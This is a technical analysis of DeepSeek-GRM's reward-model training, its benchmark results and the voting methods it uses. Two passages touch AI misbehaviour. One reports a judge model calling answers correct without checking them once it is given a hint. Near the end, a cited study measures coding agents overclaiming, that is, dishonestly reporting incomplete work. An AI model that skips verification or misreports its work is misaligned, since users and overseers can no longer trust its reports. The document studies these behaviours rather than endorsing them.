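Liu and colleagues note in their failure analysis that the weights sometimes lead to wrong results. This suggests that the weights have some influence, because the model reads them as it continues writing, but it is hard to tell how strong that influence is from a single judgement.

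Other designs tie the score more closely to the criteria. In *Focal Reward* (2026), a method for training on rubrics, GPT-4o reads each question and its rubric before training and assigns each criterion a weight. The researchers store these weights, which add up to 1 for each question, with the training data. The method then uses them to calculate the reward, either unchanged or as a base that it adjusts during training. A weight of 0.4 therefore has a known effect on the reward, unlike a "40%" in DeepSeek-GRM's text.

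*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes STEP-GRM, a judge that compares two answers and, like DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own criteria first. It sorts them into "hard rules", which are objective requirements such as length or format, and "principles", which are matters of quality such as clarity. It notes which answer each criterion favours on its own, then reaches a verdict in which hard rules come first and principles break ties. The model still combines the criteria itself, as DeepSeek-GRM does, but the notes make contradictions visible. If every criterion favours answer A and the verdict goes to B, the error is obvious, and a training procedure could penalise it. A DeepSeek-GRM critique in free text may contain the same contradiction, but it is harder to find there.

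### Do principles help an untrained judge?

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles improve existing models' judgements. The table shows the models' accuracy on Chat Hard, the harder chat section of Reward Bench.

| Judge | Without principles | With its own principles | With filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

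Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles "barely improve" the results, whereas filtered ones help significantly. This is fair for GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell by 0.2 points with its own principles, but not for Gemma-2-27B, a smaller model from Google. Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard with its own unfiltered principles, more than half of the 8.9 points it gained with filtered ones. Its result is arguably more relevant, since DeepSeek built the 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM on that model.

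One possible explanation is that GPT-4o already applies the right criteria without writing them down, while a weaker judge benefits from having to list them. Two models are too few to establish this. The scores without principles may also come from published results obtained with a different prompt, since GPT-4o's 76.1 is identical to the figure in DeepSeek's earlier report on V3. In that case, some of Gemma's gain could be due to the change of prompt.

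The filtered results need more caution because Liu and colleagues used the test items' own labels to filter the principles, keeping those whose resulting scores agreed with the label. Suppose the judge writes two sets of principles for one pair of answers, one stressing conciseness and the other thoroughness. If the label favours the shorter answer, the conciseness set passes the filter. The judge then scores the same pair again with that set in its input, which steers it towards the answer the label favours. Because the input now contains some information about the correct verdict, accuracy can rise even if the principles offer no insight into the question.

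The filtered figures therefore probably overstate how much good principles would help a judge that has to write them without seeing the label. They are still evidence that the wording of the principles affects the scores, because filtering the principles would not help if the judge ignored them. For GPT-4o the effect looks small. If the principles determined the verdict, those that had led to the right verdict once would nearly always do so again, and accuracy would approach 100% on pairs with principles that passed the filter. GPT-4o reached 77.8%, so either its verdicts depended mostly on something else or many pairs had no principles that passed.

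In actual use, there is no recorded correct verdict to filter the principles by. The gain is therefore useful only if the reward model learns to write principles that would have passed the filter.

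## Training the judge to write principles that match the labels

Self-principled critique tuning (SPCT) is DeepSeek's method for teaching a reward model to write useful principles without access to the label. In the first stage, rejective fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written judgements whose scores agreed with a preference label. In the second, reinforcement learning, it writes its own judgements and earns a reward when their scores agree with the label. Both stages select principles indirectly, keeping or reinforcing them when the scores that follow rank the right answer highest.

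### Rejective fine-tuning

The examples to imitate came from DeepSeek-V2.5, the predecessor of V3. Liu and colleagues gave it items from preference datasets, each with a query, one or more answers and a label. V2.5 judged each item three times, writing principles, a critique and scores each time. Equation 4 defines when a judgement of two or more answers is correct:

$$S_j > S_i \ \text{ for all } i \neq j, \qquad j = \arg\max_{l} r_l \tag{4}$$

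Here $r_l$ is the labelled value of answer $l$, so $j$ is the best answer according to the label. A tie for first place counts as an error because the inequality is strict. If an item has only one answer, that answer's score must equal the labelled value.

The researchers discarded every incorrect judgement. They also discarded any item that V2.5 had judged correctly all three times, because it was too easy. Suppose the label favours answer A, and the three judgements give A and B scores of 8 and 4, 7 and 7, and 5 and 6. Only the first judgement enters the training data. If all three had favoured A, none would have.

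Together, these two rules favour items on which V2.5 was unsure. If V2.5 has probability $p$ of judging an item correctly each time, independently, the expected number of judgements that survive is

$$3p - 3p^3$$

On average, about 0.28 sampled outputs are kept for an item that V2.5 gets right 95% of the time, and about 1.13 for an item it gets right half the time. The training data therefore concentrates on difficult items. This is useful, but a correct score on a difficult item can be luck, and the principles and critique behind a lucky score may be no better than the ones the researchers discarded.

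V2.5 almost never judged some items correctly. To get examples for these, the researchers also used "hinted sampling", in which the prompt reveals which answer is labelled best. V2.5 judged each item once this way, and the researchers kept the judgement if its scores agreed with the hint.

Liu and colleagues found that V2.5 sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques when given the hint, especially on reasoning tasks. For example, if the prompt reveals that 391 is the best answer to 17 × 23, V2.5 can call it correct without doing the multiplication. A model that imitates such critiques learns to call an answer correct without checking it, and in normal use it has no hint, so it may be wrong. Liu and colleagues give these shortcuts as one reason for adding reinforcement learning.

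### Reinforcement learning from labels

In the second stage, the model being trained is the judge itself, so the outputs that receive rewards are its judgements. The researchers used GRPO with groups of four, which means that the model judges the same item four times. Equation 5 gives the reward for the $i$-th judgement of $n$ answers:

$$\hat r_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the judgement is correct} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \tag{5}$$

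"Correct" means the same as in the first stage. With two or more answers, the one labelled best must score higher than every other, as in equation 4, and a lone answer's score must equal its labelled value. GRPO standardises the four rewards to give each judgement an advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability.

Suppose the label favours A and the model produces these four judgements.

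| Judgement | Score of A | Score of B | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | +1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | −1 | −1.73 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | +1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | +1 | +0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √0.75, or about 0.87. Each correct judgement therefore receives (1 − 0.5)/0.87 ≈ +0.58, and the tie receives (−1 − 0.5)/0.87 ≈ −1.73. The one mistake has three times the weight of each correct judgement. With one correct judgement and three wrong ones, the correct judgement would receive +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

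If all four judgements earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the preference label has no effect on the update. This happens about 25% of the time when the judge has a 70% chance of being right on an item, and about 66% of the time when it has a 90% chance. As the judge improves, more of the computing time goes to items whose labels don't affect its training.

The advantage applies to every token of a judgement, including the principles, the critique and the scores. Training therefore makes a sensible critique less probable if it ends in a wrong score, and a poor critique more probable if it ends in the right one. The method depends on such accidents averaging out over many judgements. Suppose, on a certain kind of question, judgements that put most weight on correctness agree with the label 70% of the time, and those that put most weight on friendliness agree 50% of the time.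 Their average rewards are +0.4 and 0, so the model gradually comes to emphasise correctness. If the labels had favoured friendlier answers, the same procedure would have taught it to emphasise friendliness.

This stage has two advantages over imitation. The model practises without a hint, which it won't have later, and it learns from its mistakes, not only from successful judgements.

But equation 5 rewards the judge only for giving the best answer the highest score, regardless of the size of the scores. Scores of 8 and 4 earn the same reward as 6 and 5, and with five answers, the order of the other four has no effect. This is a limitation of SPCT if DeepSeek-GRM's scores later serve as rewards for another model, because GRPO uses the size of every gap between scores when a group has more than two answers.

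### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Like InstructGPT's training, this stage includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, here the fine-tuned judge. In its original form, GRPO estimates the penalty for each token as

$$\beta\,(u - \ln u - 1), \qquad u = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives the token, $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives it, and $\beta$ is the drift coefficient. If the two probabilities are equal, $u$ is 1 and the penalty is zero. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.08. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, $u$ is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.08 × 0.64, or about 0.05. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 costs only about 0.001.

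This is a strong penalty by DeepSeek's standards, since Guo and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 when training R1. Liu and colleagues didn't separately reward the judge for following the output format. They relied on the penalty to preserve the format it had learned in fine-tuning.

When the penalty coefficient was too small, the judge collapsed on some parts of the benchmarks, including the chat questions in Reward Bench and the harmlessness questions in RMB, and became biased towards other areas. This is probably because equation 5 rewards agreement across the whole training set, so the judge can improve on common types of item while getting worse at rarer ones. The penalty discourages this trade-off.

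If this explanation is right, the final judge's ability to recognise a harmless answer depends partly on what it could do before reinforcement learning. The preference labels alone did not maintain that ability. The idea that SPCT discovers good principles from labels therefore has limits, because an important group of judgements got worse when the labels had more influence.

### Data, base models and computing time

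The fine-tuning stage used about 1,256,000 examples, of which only 15% were judgements.

| Stage | Type of data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rejective fine-tuning | General instructions with answers | 1,070,000 |
| Rejective fine-tuning | Sampled judgements that passed the filter | 186,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Items with preference labels | 237,000 |

The preference data drew on five public datasets:

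- MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers sampled solutions and used the known final answers to separate correct from incorrect ones.
- UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers from many different models. The researchers relabelled part of it because of quality problems.
- OffsetBias, which contains pairs designed to counteract common biases of judges, such as a preference for long answers.
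- Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, a selection of about 80,000 pairs from other public datasets.
- HelpSteer2-Preference, in which human annotators compared two answers to each prompt.

DeepSeek-GRM-27B starts from Gemma-2-27B, and the 16-billion-parameter version starts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Training took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs, with 19.2 hours for fine-tuning and 15.6 for reinforcement learning. The total of roughly 4,500 GPU hours is close to the 5,000 that DeepSeek reports for all of V3's post-training, although V3 used a newer type of GPU.

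The researchers also fine-tuned larger judges, up to 671 billion parameters, but lacked the computing resources to train any model above 27 billion with reinforcement learning. It is therefore unknown whether reinforcement learning would help a much stronger judge as much. It might help less, because a stronger judge would agree with the labels more often from the start, so more of its groups would have four equal rewards.

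### What each stage contributes

Liu and colleagues measured each part's contribution by retraining without it. Their overall score is the unweighted average of four accuracies, from Reward Bench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB. Each model judged each item once, without voting. They trained all versions in this table on the general instruction data.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
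|---|---|---|
| Without sampled judgements | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| With sampled judgements | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Adding either part alone raised the score by about 2.6 or 2.7 points. Adding both raised it by 3.8, well short of the 5.3 expected if the gains had simply added up, so the model seems to learn much of the same thing from both stages. The model that skipped the sampled judgements never imitated a filtered judgement from V2.5, but it still came within 1.2 points of the full version by trial and error against the labels.

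Removing the general instruction data lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 68.8 to 63.3, a larger drop than removing the sampled judgements caused. Some of this loss may come from training on far fewer examples, since the general instructions made up 85% of the data. But it makes sense that a judge needs to understand and answer questions before it can grade other answers to them.

The sampled judgements written without a hint helped more than the hinted ones. The fine-tuned model scored 67.4 when trained without them and 68.0 when trained without the hinted ones. The hinted judgements still helped despite their shortcuts, though Liu and colleagues suspect the shortcuts made them less useful.

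V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters, scores 67.1 on the same average, lower than the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model that learned to imitate its judgements. The filter may explain this, because it used labels that V2.5 did not have when judging without a hint, and the smaller model was trained mostly on judgements that V2.5 got right.

Differences of about one point need some caution. On a benchmark the size of Reward Bench (2,985 prompts), an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of prompts alone. Averaging four benchmarks reduces this error, but retraining with a different random seed could also change the score. The 2.6-point gain from reinforcement learning without sampled judgements is therefore more convincing than the 1.1-point gain with them.

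### Comparison with scalar reward models

To compare SPCT with other methods, Liu and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model based on Gemma-2-27B, using as much of the same data as each method allowed. The table adds each model's average without RMB.

| Reward model | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Judge, trained with SPCT | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
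| Bradley–Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 | 72.2 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 70.5 |
| PairRM | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, fine-tuning only | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, both stages | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 70.2 |

DeepSeek-GRM has the highest overall score, 0.9 points ahead of PairRM. It beats PairRM by 10.8 points on RMB, and without that benchmark it would fall behind PairRM, the Bradley–Terry model and CLoud.

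Leaving out RMB would be unfair, because it covers many everyday situations and because two of the three remaining scores in the average would come from PPE. If PPE's two parts counted as one benchmark, DeepSeek-GRM's lead over PairRM would grow to 2.2 points. The ranking is sensitive to how one combines the tests. Liu and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek-GRM is less biased towards particular areas than scalar models, and the table supports this to some extent. The Bradley–Terry model is the best of the group on both parts of PPE and the worst on RMB.

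DeepSeek-GRM may agree with RMB partly because it works much as GPT-4 did when it produced RMB's labels. All the models that write text did better on RMB than the two that only return numbers. On PPE's preference part, whose labels come from Chatbot Arena users, every model with a numerical output beat the two kinds that give their verdict in text. For predicting what such users will prefer, these results favour the simpler scalar model.

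The comparison with LLM-as-a-Judge is better controlled because that judge also writes principles and was trained with SPCT. DeepSeek-GRM scored 2.1 points higher overall, so scoring responses separately seems to work at least as well as picking a winner.

Some existing models scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM did with a single judgement. Liu and colleagues list overall scores of 71.3 for GPT-4o and 70.5 for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a scalar model from Nvidia with more than twelve times as many parameters as DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-GRM overtook both only when it combined many judgements with the help of the meta reward model.

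### The weakness on verifiable tasks

DeepSeek-GRM did worst on the correctness part of PPE, where it picked the right answer 59.8% of the time, less than 10 points better than guessing. The Bradley–Terry model reached 66.7%. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-GRM's score by only 0.2 points on this part, compared with 2.0 on RMB.

The training labels are probably not the main problem, because the Bradley–Terry model learned more from compatible data on the same base model. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of reasoning problems and their answers, while a generative judge needs stronger reasoning to examine the answers thoroughly. A scalar model can give a low score to a solution that resembles the wrong ones it saw in training, even if its output doesn't identify the error. DeepSeek-GRM has to base its score on a written critique, so a critique that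 misses the error, or finds one that isn't there, moves the score in the wrong direction.

With a reference answer in its input, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on verifiable tasks rose to 91.6%. This indicates that the judge can usually use a correct solution but often can't work one out. The result doesn't make the comparison with scalar models more favourable, since the 66.7% came without a reference. The method is also limited to tasks that have a reference answer, and a simple program could check the answers to many of those. A judge that reads text is still useful when correct answers can take many forms, such as a proof or a short explanation.

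DeepSeek warns in its model card that DeepSeek-GRM performs worse on queries that need a lot of reasoning or outside factual knowledge, and suggests rule-based checks for them. It recommends using the model as a source of rewards for tasks that cannot be verified. This division is sensible, but many open-ended questions also involve facts. If the judge misses a wrong date in a history essay, it may reward the essay for its clarity, and no rule-based check will catch the mistake.

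Other reward models also have trouble with reasoning. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) analysed reward models that help language models with reasoning tasks at inference time, and found that a reward model can worsen performance on simple questions. Their result supports caution about using reward models this way, but they studied reward models more generally and did not measure DeepSeek-GRM's own weakness.

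### The released models and later work

Liu and colleagues posted their paper in April 2025 as a preprint under review. DeepSeek later released the weights of the 16- and 27-billion-parameter models, so other researchers can run the judges and read their principles instead of relying on selected examples. All the accuracies above come from DeepSeek, which also designed the method, chose the data and trained most of the competing models.

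The model card offers the two released judges as options for local use. For production, DeepSeek recommends V3, which it calls superior because it is larger and has more recent training data. V3 scored only slightly higher on Reward Bench, with 87.0 from one judgement in DeepSeek's earlier report against 86.0 for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, although the prompts differed. SPCT can therefore bring a fairly small model close to a much larger one on a familiar test. DeepSeek's recommendation suggests that it does not expect this to hold across the wider range of questions in production.

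*RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter judge, built by other developers, that writes a structured rubric or a chain of reasoning before selecting the better answer. Like DeepSeek-GRM, it works out its criteria for the case at hand. Its output is closer to that of LLM-as-a-Judge because it gives a preference instead of a score for each answer.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, address a limitation that remains in SPCT. Equation 5 assumes that each item has one best answer, regardless of who asked the question. Two users may reasonably want different things, such as a short reply or a detailed one, and a label that marks one answer as best cannot represent both preferences. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier personalised reward models for reducing varied preferences to a small, fixed set of principles, and build a generative reward model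 that adapts its judgements to the user. *P-GenRM* reports an average improvement of about 2.3% on benchmarks for personalised reward models, and roughly 3% more from extra computation during judging. These benchmarks test agreement with particular users, so the gains can't be compared with DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9. They suggest that a judge can predict preferences more accurately when given information about the user, which SPCT's labels do not contain.

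## Combining repeated judgements

The accuracies so far come from one judgement per item, written at temperature 0. At a higher temperature, DeepSeek-GRM writes different principles, critiques and scores each time. Liu and colleagues take several such judgements of the same answers and add up each answer's scores, a method they call voting.

### Adding the scores

Equation 6 gives the total for answer $y_i$ after $k$ judgements:

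$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}, \qquad \{S_{i,j}\}_{i=1}^{n} = f_{\text{extract}}(C_j) \tag{6}$$

Here $C_j$ is the text of the $j$-th judgement and $S_{i,j}$ is the score it gives to answer $y_i$. The model writes a new list of principles for every judgement, and Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers each time. Averaging the scores instead of adding them up would make no difference, because the ranking would stay the same and GRPO cancels any common factor.

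A single judgement can give an answer only ten scores, from 1 to 10. The total of $k$ judgements runs from $k$ to $10k$, which allows 73 totals for eight judgements and 289 for 32. Suppose the judge scores two answers either 7 or 8, giving A an 8 in 30% of judgements and B an 8 in 60%, independently. A single judgement scores B higher 42% of the time, scores A higher 12% of the time and ties otherwise. After 32 judgements, the expected totals are about 234 for A and 243 for B, and B is ahead about 99% of the time.

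Adding up repeated scores gives a finer scale, but this only helps if the scores vary between judgements. A judge that gives both answers a 7 every time will give both a total of 224 after 32 judgements. Repeating the judgement doesn't help a scalar reward model either, because it gives the same answer the same score every time.

Adding scores can also pick a different winner from counting wins. Suppose three judgements give two answers scores of 9 and 2, 6 and 7, and 6 and 7. The first answer wins by 21 to 16, although two of the three judgements favour the second. Liu and colleagues prefer totals because a judge that can only name a winner cannot express a slight difference. But the reward in SPCT ignores the size of the gap, so the training does not directly encourage the judge to reserve large gaps for cases where it is more likely to be right.

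### A coding example

Liu and colleagues print three judgements of a programming task. The user wants a JavaScript function that lists the first terms of a sequence. Even-numbered terms equal 1 + n/2. Odd-numbered terms, from the third onwards, equal the sum of the two terms before and the one after. The term after an odd-numbered term is even-numbered, so the code can calculate it as 1 + (n + 1)/2. The second answer does this correctly. The first answer adds an extra n, which makes the third term 11 instead of the 8 given in the prompt.

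The model received the answers in reverse order for the second and third judgements. The table lists the scores in the original answer order, along with the meta reward model's rating of each judgement.

| Judgement | First answer (wrong) | Second answer (right) | Meta rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |
| Total without judgement 1 | 12 | 19 | |

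The three judgements use nearly the same principles. All give 40% of the weight to calculating the sequence correctly. The second and third share the same four criteria and weights, and the first divides the remaining 60% slightly differently. The first judgement fails because its critique treats the second answer's "1 + (i + 1) / 2", which is correct, as an error, so both answers are marked as having a mistake. In this example, repetition helps mainly by correcting a misreading of the code, rather than by adding a wider range of principles.

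The correct code came first in both judgements that favoured it, so a preference for the first position may have contributed, but three judgements are too few to tell. The scores are also generous, since code that fails one of the prompt's examples still scores 5 and 7 in the two critiques that point out the mistake.

### The meta reward model

The meta reward model is a scalar model, also based on Gemma-2-27B, that rates DeepSeek-GRM's judgements. It reads the query, the answers, and the principles and critique, and returns one number $m$. The researchers train it with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

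$$-c\ln p-(1-c)\ln(1-p), \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the judgement was correct, meaning that it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best, and 0 otherwise. The model's estimate of the probability that the judgement was correct is $p$. The ratings of 1.3 and 1.7 correspond to probabilities of about 79% and 84%, and −15.8 corresponds to about one in seven million.

The meta reward model's training data includes the judgements that DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote for the fine-tuning stage without a hint. Fine-tuning discarded the wrong ones, but here they serve as negative examples. The researchers added three judgements per item from DeepSeek-GRM-27B, so that the meta reward model would learn from the kind of text it later has to rate. At inference, it rates all $k$ judgements, and only the $k_{\text{meta}}$ highest-rated ones count towards the total. By default, $k_{\text{meta}}$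 is half of $k$.

In the coding example, the first judgement is a tie, so dropping it takes the same amount from both totals and leaves the lead at 7 points. Filtering changes the outcome only when it removes judgements that favour one answer over another. The tie's very low rating may also not reflect any insight into the code. Ties always count as wrong in training, so the meta reward model could learn to reject them without checking anything else.

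### How much accuracy voting adds

The next table gives DeepSeek-GRM-27B's accuracy with different numbers of judgements. The first row uses greedy decoding (temperature 0), and the others use a temperature of 0.5.

| Judgements | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 1 | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
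| 8 | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8, with meta reward model | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32, with meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report an RMB score of 69.0 with 32 judgements in their main results table, but 69.7 in their detailed table. Only 69.7 is consistent with their overall score of 71.0.

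DeepSeek compares voting with a single judgement sampled at temperature 0.5, and by that measure 32 judgements add 3.1 points. This overstates the benefit of voting, because a developer who could run only one judgement would use greedy decoding, which scores 69.9. Compared with greedy decoding, plain voting with 32 judgements adds 1.1 points, and the meta reward model adds another 1.8. The difference is clearest on RMB, where sampling at 0.5 lowers the score by 4.6 points and most of the gain from voting recovers that loss.

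The choice of baseline also affects the claim that SPCT makes a judge benefit more from repetition.

| Judge | Greedy | One sample | Eight samples | Gain over one sample | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| CLoud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, fine-tuning only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, both stages | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | +2.7 | +0.7 |

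Reinforcement learning almost doubles the benefit of voting over a single sample, from 1.5 to 2.7 points. The benefit over greedy decoding rises from 0.5 to 0.7 points, a difference too small to mean much. LLM-as-a-Judge stays below its greedy score with eight unweighted votes, but reaches 68.1 when each vote is weighted by the probability the model gave that verdict.

Voting improved DeepSeek-GRM's score even in a version that writes no principles. That version scored 67.5 with one greedy judgement and 68.0 with eight votes, a gain of 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the full model. Liu and colleagues suggest that voting works because more principles represent more points of view, but their own results offer little support for this.

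Voting helped more when the judge rated each answer alone. The ReaLMistake benchmark contains single answers, some with errors, and measures the probability that a sound answer scores higher than a faulty one. DeepSeek-GRM's result rose from 72.2% to 74.4% with eight judgements. The finer scale from voting probably helps here, because many sound and faulty answers tie when there are only ten possible scores.

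Voting did not improve DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on the coding questions in PPE's correctness part. The model picked the working program 50.1% of the time with one greedy judgement, 49.9% with 32 votes, and 50.8% with the meta reward model. The Bradley–Terry model scored 68.8%. The three judgements of the sequence task are therefore a poor guide to how well DeepSeek-GRM usually judges code.

Other judges respond differently to temperature. *Rating Roulette*, a 2025 paper on judges that contradict themselves, found that turning sampling off lowered accuracy, the reverse of DeepSeek-GRM's result. It also found that a majority vote over three runs was more accurate than a single run on average. *VideoRewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for questions about videos, attributes an earlier failure of voting to a temperature of 0.2 and recommends 1.0 for most such models. In its tests, a judge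 trained with reinforcement learning gained 14.3% from nine votes, compared with 5.5% for an untrained base model. That fits Liu and colleagues' claim about training, but the baseline is again a single vote.

### What the meta reward model contributes

The meta reward model accounts for more of the final gain than voting does. Eight judgements score 72.0 with it, one point higher than 32 judgements without it. Liu and colleagues also varied how many of the 32 judgements the model kept.

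| Judgements kept | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| 8 | 89.7 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 16 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| All 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |

DeepSeek describes the method as robust to the number of judgements the meta reward model keeps. The overall score changes little, but keeping only the highest-rated judgement instead of all 32 raises accuracy on PPE's correctness part by 4.8 points and lowers accuracy on RMB by 4.5. The Bradley–Terry model is also strong on PPE and weak on RMB.

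One explanation is that the meta reward model partly rates the answers themselves. Its input includes the query and the answers as well as the critique, so it can give high ratings to judgements that match its own assessment of the answers. If so, filtering makes the final score partly reflect a scalar model's assessment, by selecting the critiques that agree with it. This could be tested by hiding the answers from the meta reward model, or by averaging DeepSeek-GRM's scores with those of the Bradley–Terry model and checking whether the result is as good as with filtering.

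The filter also makes the judgements harder to inspect. A person can read DeepSeek-GRM's critique to see why it gave an answer a 5, but can't see why the meta reward model discarded that judgement.

### Comparison with larger models

Liu and colleagues claim that repeated judgements can do more for a judge than a larger model. The evidence comes from Reward Bench alone.

| Judge | Training | Judgements | Reward Bench |
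|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | Fine-tuning only | 1 | 84.5 |
| 27 billion | Fine-tuning only | 8 | 85.3 |
| 27 billion | Both stages | 1 | 86.0 |
| 27 billion | Both stages | 32 | 88.5 |
| 27 billion, with meta reward model | Both stages | 8 | 89.8 |
| 236 billion | Reduced fine-tuning | 1 | 85.3 |
| 671 billion | Reduced fine-tuning | 1 | 88.4 |

With 32 votes, the small judge matches the largest one, and with the meta reward model it scores higher. But the larger judges had no reinforcement learning and were fine-tuned on only 50,000 sampled judgements, far fewer than the small judge. The fairest comparison is with the small judge after fine-tuning only, which scores 85.3 with eight votes, about 3 points below the largest judge's single judgement.

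The largest judge could vote as well. V3, the model on which it is based, already reached 89.6 with six votes and no SPCT.

Sampling the small judge repeatedly doesn't necessarily save computation either. It uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. If the judgements are equally long, 32 from the small judge take about 23 times as much computation as one from V3 (32 × 27/37). But the small judge needs far less memory, which matters to a developer with few GPUs.

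Liu and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, which uses its extra computation for a long chain of reasoning before giving a single verdict. On a sample of 300 items, it averaged 84.9, below the 236-billion-parameter judge. But it scored 95.6 on reasoning questions, compared with 86.9 for 32 votes from DeepSeek-GRM and 91.0 with the meta reward model. For problems with a right answer, reasoning at length once seems to help more than judging briefly 32 times. R1's low average comes mainly from the safety questions, where it scored 73.3, and the harder chat questions.

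### Cost and use in training

A developer can run the judgements in parallel, so Liu and colleagues expect eight of them to take little more time than one. Each judgement still adds computation. With InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, judging one group of answers to each prompt 32 times would produce 992,000 written judgements, all of which the meta reward model would need to process.

Liu and colleagues suggest writing the principles in advance and storing them. This would suit a fixed set of answers, but during reinforcement learning the policy produces new answers at every step, so stored principles would have to depend on the question alone.

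None of these tests trained a policy, and Liu and colleagues left using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *RRC* on whether votes improve the policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using generative reward models that pick the better of two answers. In one version of their method, the reward model compares each new answer with a few stored reference answers, and the reward is the number of references the new answer beats. The table gives the policy's results on AlpacaEval 2.

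| Policy | Size of reward model | One vote | Eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | 3 billion | 35.8 | 37.5 |
| Reasons before answering | 8 billion | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answers directly | 3 billion | 32.8 | 34.9 |
| Answers directly | 8 billion | 35.2 | 34.8 |

Eight votes added about two points in three cases and nothing in the fourth. Wang and colleagues found that further votes kept helping, though each added less. Their comparisons require 512 calls to the judge for a single prompt with eight answers, eight references and eight votes, whereas DeepSeek-GRM can score all eight answers together and needs eight calls for eight votes.

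### Where more judgements stop helping

DeepSeek-GRM gained 0.7 points over greedy decoding from the first eight votes and only 0.4 from the next 24. Other judges also gain most from the first few votes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six models check whether research reports and coding sessions met specific requirements. Most of the gain from voting came within three to five votes.

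The gains level off in mathematics too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) measured the share of wrong solutions a judge rejects when it may reject at most 5% of the correct ones. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 lowered this share from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems and left it at 35.6% on another. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a reward model that had already chosen its criteria from many candidates improved only from 69.95% to 70.18% when the number of samples rose from 1 to 32.

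Some strong judges are so consistent that there is little disagreement to average out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified how honestly coding agents had reported incomplete work, and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of 774 cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found less stable judges, whose single verdicts matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and recommends at least 10 to 20 trials where confidence matters. Both figures measure a judge's consistency rather than its accuracy.

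Voting can make a judge less accurate. If each judgement of an item is independently right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Taking the votes from different models instead helps less than the number of votes suggests, because different models' errors also overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

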